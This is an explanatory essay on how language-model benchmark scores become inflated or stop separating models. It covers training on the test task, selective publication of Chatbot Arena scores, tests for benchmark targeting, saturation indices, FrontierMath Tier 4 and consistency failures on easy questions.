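Developers of language models now choose their own training text, much of it from the web, and often keep it secret. They also build one model for many purposes, so people judge it by its scores on dozens of tests. In the 2010s, researchers fine-tuned every language model on the same task examples before comparing them. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, they mostly stopped and put a few worked examples in the prompt instead. A higher score can now mean that a model is better, or only that its developer prepared it better for the test.

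Outsiders can't inspect most training data, but they can compare many published scores for signs that developers targeted particular benchmarks.

### Practising for a type of question

If a developer adds thousands of multiple-choice questions to a model's training data, the model will probably do better on every multiple-choice test, even if none of the questions come from an actual benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task", which is different from contamination. Qwen's developers did it deliberately when they included instructions and answers in the model's early training data. It can also happen indirectly, as when the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 used benchmark scores to choose between mixtures of training text.

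Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider this cheating. They wanted to know how much of the apparent progress in language models it could explain, so they tested 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion adjustable numbers, on two benchmarks. One was GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems, and the other was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around the time developers began to report such practices, and fitted this formula:

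accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

r is the score from guessing, C is the amount of computation used in training, and c is the point below which models score no better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage over older models trained with the same amount of computation.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it again, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. To check their explanation, they also tried to reproduce the newer models' advantage by fine-tuning copies of the older models and comparing them with the originals.

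| Comparison | Test | Advantage at first | Advantage after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| Newer models over older ones | GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Practised copies of older models over the originals | MMLU | 8.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Practised copies of older models over the originals | GSM8K | 22.3 points | 0.6 points |

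None of the advantages in the last column is statistically significant. Practice helped the older models much more than the newer ones, which suggests that the newer ones had already had a lot of it.

Another experiment shows that the newer models' lead depends on the format of the questions. Testers usually score HellaSwag by checking which answer option has the highest probability under the model as a continuation of the text, without showing the model a list of options. In this format, newer and older models did about equally well. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 11.4 points. The same change gave them a lead of 12.0 points on ARC, a set of school science questions. Removing the list of options from MMLU nearly eliminated the newer models' lead.

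Both formats used the same questions, so memorised questions are an unlikely explanation. The newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing much more. A fresh test set such as GSM1k, which has new questions of the same type, therefore can't detect this kind of preparation.

A very low score can mislead in the same way. Small models did no better than guessing on MMLU before they were trained on practice questions. After training on 64,000 of these questions, models began to beat guessing with about a twentieth of the computation previously needed. Some of the small models may have learned answers that they couldn't give in the required form.

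Equal practice also changed the rankings. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the 56 models moved by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, and one model moved by 21 places. These changes are much larger than those researchers found when they re-created ImageNet's test set. The Qwen 1.5 models had looked clearly better than the Llama 2 and Pythia models, but after equal practice none of the three families did better than its training computation would predict.

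Which ranking is more useful depends on how the model will be used. A company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own data is better served by the ranking made after all models have had equal training on the task. The original ranking is more useful to someone who wants arithmetic problems solved now, because a model trained on arithmetic is better at it. The case for correcting scores is stronger for MMLU, because few people need a model to answer multiple-choice questions.

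The result also applies only to models trained with similar amounts of computation. Many newer models were better because they were trained with more. Developers had also learned to get the same performance from smaller models, which are cheaper to run. The version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters roughly matched the version of Llama 2 with 70 billion.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their remedy, giving every model the same practice before testing, to the handling of altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, and the organisers let everyone train that way instead of banning it. Equal practice is harder to arrange for language models. It takes extra computation, and testers can't fine-tune a model unless its developer gives them access. They may also lack suitable practice material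 if the developer prepared the model with private data.

### Publishing the best of several scores

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began in 2023, has no fixed questions to practise on. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates how strong each competitor is from who beat whom. On the scale the Arena uses, the chance that model A beats model B is

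1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where A and B are the two scores. A model with a lead of 100 points should win about 64% of the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published only one score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. The paper found no private tests by university labs.

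Publishing only the best result raises a score even if all the versions are equally good. Every score contains some random error, because it depends on which visitors happened to vote and what they asked. Suppose the standard error is 11 points, which is realistic for a newly tested model. The best of several equally good versions will then, on average, exceed its true score by this much:

| Versions tested | Expected excess |
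|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 17 points |
| 27 | 22 points |
| 50 | 25 points |

The excess grows slowly, as expected from the mathematics of repeated testing when models are fixed in advance. In practice, versions also differ in quality, so part of the gain is real. If their true scores also had a standard deviation of 11 points, the highest-scoring of 27 versions would be about 31 points above the average version, and about half of that gain would come from luck rather than quality.

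Singh and colleagues tried this on the Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects that the identical copies' scores have overlapping margins of error. It is right that a 17-point gap is ordinary noise, but a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from this noise.

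LMArena has a better argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation. In one part of their paper, they report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another, a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. These figures can't both be right for the same simulation, because testing more versions should increase the gain. LMArena points out that the size of the gain depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which Singh and colleagues chose. LMArena estimates that a developer gains about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

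That estimate is plausible. If each version received 3,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, the standard error of its score would be about six points, and the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high. This excess shrinks as new visitors vote on the published model, because their votes played no part in selecting it.

LMArena says that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that helping developers find their best model is good. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, complained that LMArena's first reply ignored the main problem, which is that companies have a reason to keep trying versions until one does well if they can hide their worse scores. LMArena later promised that when a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000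 new votes. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every score, including those of private versions.

Fresh votes can remove the luck from a score, but they don't undo the Arena's effect on which version a company releases. A developer often finishes with several versions that are good at different things. If it uses the Arena to choose between them, it will release the one that Arena visitors like best, which may not be the best at programming or medicine.

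Companies can also train their models on the questions that Arena visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received less than a third. In an experiment, they increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions taken from the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena replies that a language model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result may not apply to human votes. The experiment shows what a company could gain from the data, but it doesn't show that any company used the data this way.

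Neither side was neutral, because several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own policies.

### A test for inflated scores

If companies work towards particular benchmarks, their models should do better on those than on comparable benchmarks they ignore. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and found no clear difference.

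They first needed a way to compare models that had taken different tests. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

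Ho and colleagues counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight leading AI companies had published a score on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because those that companies ignored tended to be newer and harder. This left nine optimized-for benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, to compare with ten others. They estimated each model's capability once from each group, using one shared benchmark at a time to put both estimates on the same scale.

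Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks they were optimized for. Ho and colleagues describe this as a sixth of a year of progress, but at 0.55 units a year it is closer to a fifth, or about two and a half months.

To see whether chance could explain the gap, they repeatedly split the benchmarks into two random groups and measured the gap each time. If random groups often differ by as much as the real ones, the real gap isn't good evidence of anything beyond chance. The share of random splits with a gap at least as large ranged from 10% to 37%, depending on the shared benchmark, and averaged 22%. Researchers usually want this share to be below 5%.

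A result like this can mean that there is no inflation or that the test is too weak to detect it. With only 19 benchmarks, the test had little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. If 22% of random divisions produce a gap of 0.12 or more, random gaps are typically between 0.10 and 0.16 units. The true gap would then need to be roughly 0.3 to 0.4 units, or six to eight months of progress, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The result is good evidence against very large inflation, but it does not rule out a moderate amount.

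The method would also miss inflation that affected all models equally, so it is better at finding gains that only some models have. If every company's scores on a benchmark rose by the same amount, the formula could fit them by lowering the benchmark's estimated difficulty instead of raising the models' estimated capability.

Published scores, like the product announcements that Baack and colleagues studied, are only a rough sign of which benchmarks companies worked towards. Ho and colleagues also left out systems built specially for one benchmark, such as programs that help a model with SWE-bench tasks. Google DeepMind, one of the eight companies, funded the study and employed two of its authors.

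The result doesn't necessarily contradict the advantages of 7 and 19 points that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, because the two studies tested for different effects. Practice on multiple-choice questions raised scores on several tests with that format. If practice carries over between tests like this, it will raise scores on benchmarks that companies ignore as well as on those they advertise, and Ho and colleagues' comparison won't detect it. Companies may therefore be preparing their models for broad types of task more than for individual benchmarks.

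A single capability figure predicted most scores fairly well, but Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic puts more effort into programming and Google into images. The scores can't show whether any such focus was meant to improve benchmark results or to meet customer demand.

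### How many benchmarks have stopped separating models

A benchmark that companies work towards should stop separating the best models sooner. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* looked for this in 60 text-based benchmarks for language models. It measured saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with a margin of error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

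The index is close to 1 when the gap is much smaller than the margin of error and close to 0 when it is much larger. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

That count depends heavily on how the study calculated the standard error (SE). The usual formula divides by the number of test questions, n, but the study divided by the square root of n so that a few enormous tests would not dominate the results. Suppose the top model scores 92% on a test of 1,000 questions and the fifth scores 88%. With the study's formula, SE is 7.5 points and the index is 0.75, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated. With the usual formula, SE is 1.3 points and the index is almost zero.

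To test the effect of this choice, the study also calculated saturation with the usual formula. The order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The ranking of benchmarks is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

The index also does not measure how high the scores are. If the five best models all scored about 30%, a benchmark could have an index near 1 even though it would be stagnated rather than saturated by the study's definition.

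Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated. The saturated share rose from 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5% of those more than five years old, but with so few benchmarks the trend wasn't statistically significant. The study's selection rules may have hidden a stronger trend. Benchmarks needed recent scores, and many came from companies' reports, where each had to appear at least five times. Old benchmarks that companies had dropped because they were saturated were therefore less likely to qualify.

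The study also compared different kinds of benchmark:

| Feature | Finding | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Experts chose or wrote the questions | Less saturation at similar ages | The groups also differed in age |
| Test data hidden | No clear difference | Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks hid their data |
| Open-ended answers | No clear difference from multiple choice | None as to age, which was similar |
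| Several languages | Less saturation | These benchmarks were 16 months younger on average |
| More test questions | Less saturation | The index depends partly on test size |

Four benchmarks are too few to show that hiding the test data makes no difference. Hiding the data also can't stop a benchmark from saturating when models get better at the task. Its main purpose is to make the scores trustworthy, and a hidden test may have done that well even if every model scores 98% on it.

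Expert-made questions probably last longer because they are harder, but that may not keep them unsaturated for long. The study, whose data ran to late 2025, gives ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, as an example of an unsaturated benchmark. In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the same series.

### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

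FrontierMath Tier 4, run by the research group Epoch AI, is a set of unpublished, research-level mathematics problems written by experts. When it launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the benchmark saturated.

One reason to look closely at this score is that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an account of earlier tests, says that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. The earlier results give no sign that this access helped. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in two attempts, and five of them were among the withheld 20. If access had made no difference, we would expect three or four of the eight to be withheld problems.

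FrontierMath became saturated mainly because models became very good at mathematics. OpenAI's access to some of the problems can't explain the 2026 score, unless the revision greatly changed how many problems were hidden. A model that had solved only the problems OpenAI could see would have scored 58%, so GPT-6 Astra must have solved nearly all of the hidden ones too to reach 97.6%. OpenAI's models have also helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, whose answers could not have been in the training data.

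### Being right every time

Models that do well on research mathematics still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, collects 544 such questions, based on ones that at least one model had got wrong. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and on slightly different versions of a question, the average for these five fell to 86%.

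How far a score falls under the stricter rule depends on how the model's mistakes are distributed. Suppose a model gives the right answer 97% of the time and has to answer each question correctly five times. If it always fails on the same 3% of questions, its score stays at 97%. If it has a 3% chance of a mistake on every try, it gets all five right only 0.97⁵ = 86% of the time. The observed drop suggests that many of the mistakes are slips on questions the models usually answer correctly.

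A single accuracy figure can't show whether a model always gets certain types of question wrong or makes mistakes at random. The difference matters to users, who can learn to avoid the first kind of error but not the second. An agent that has to complete 50 steps correctly, with a 3% chance of failure at each, would finish only about 22% of its jobs if it never noticed and corrected an error.

Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each of 315 draft questions with only pen and paper, and kept 136 of the questions that at least three of them had solved. Individual answers to these 136 questions were right 90.8% of the time, and people typically took about a minute. The best models scored higher on a single try. Choosing questions that people had just solved probably made the human score a little too high, much as choosing the best of several Arena scores inflates a model's score.

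The human figure can't be compared with the models' 86%, because each person answered a question only once. The questions came from known model failures, so models are probably more consistent on ordinary tasks. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining mistakes, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.
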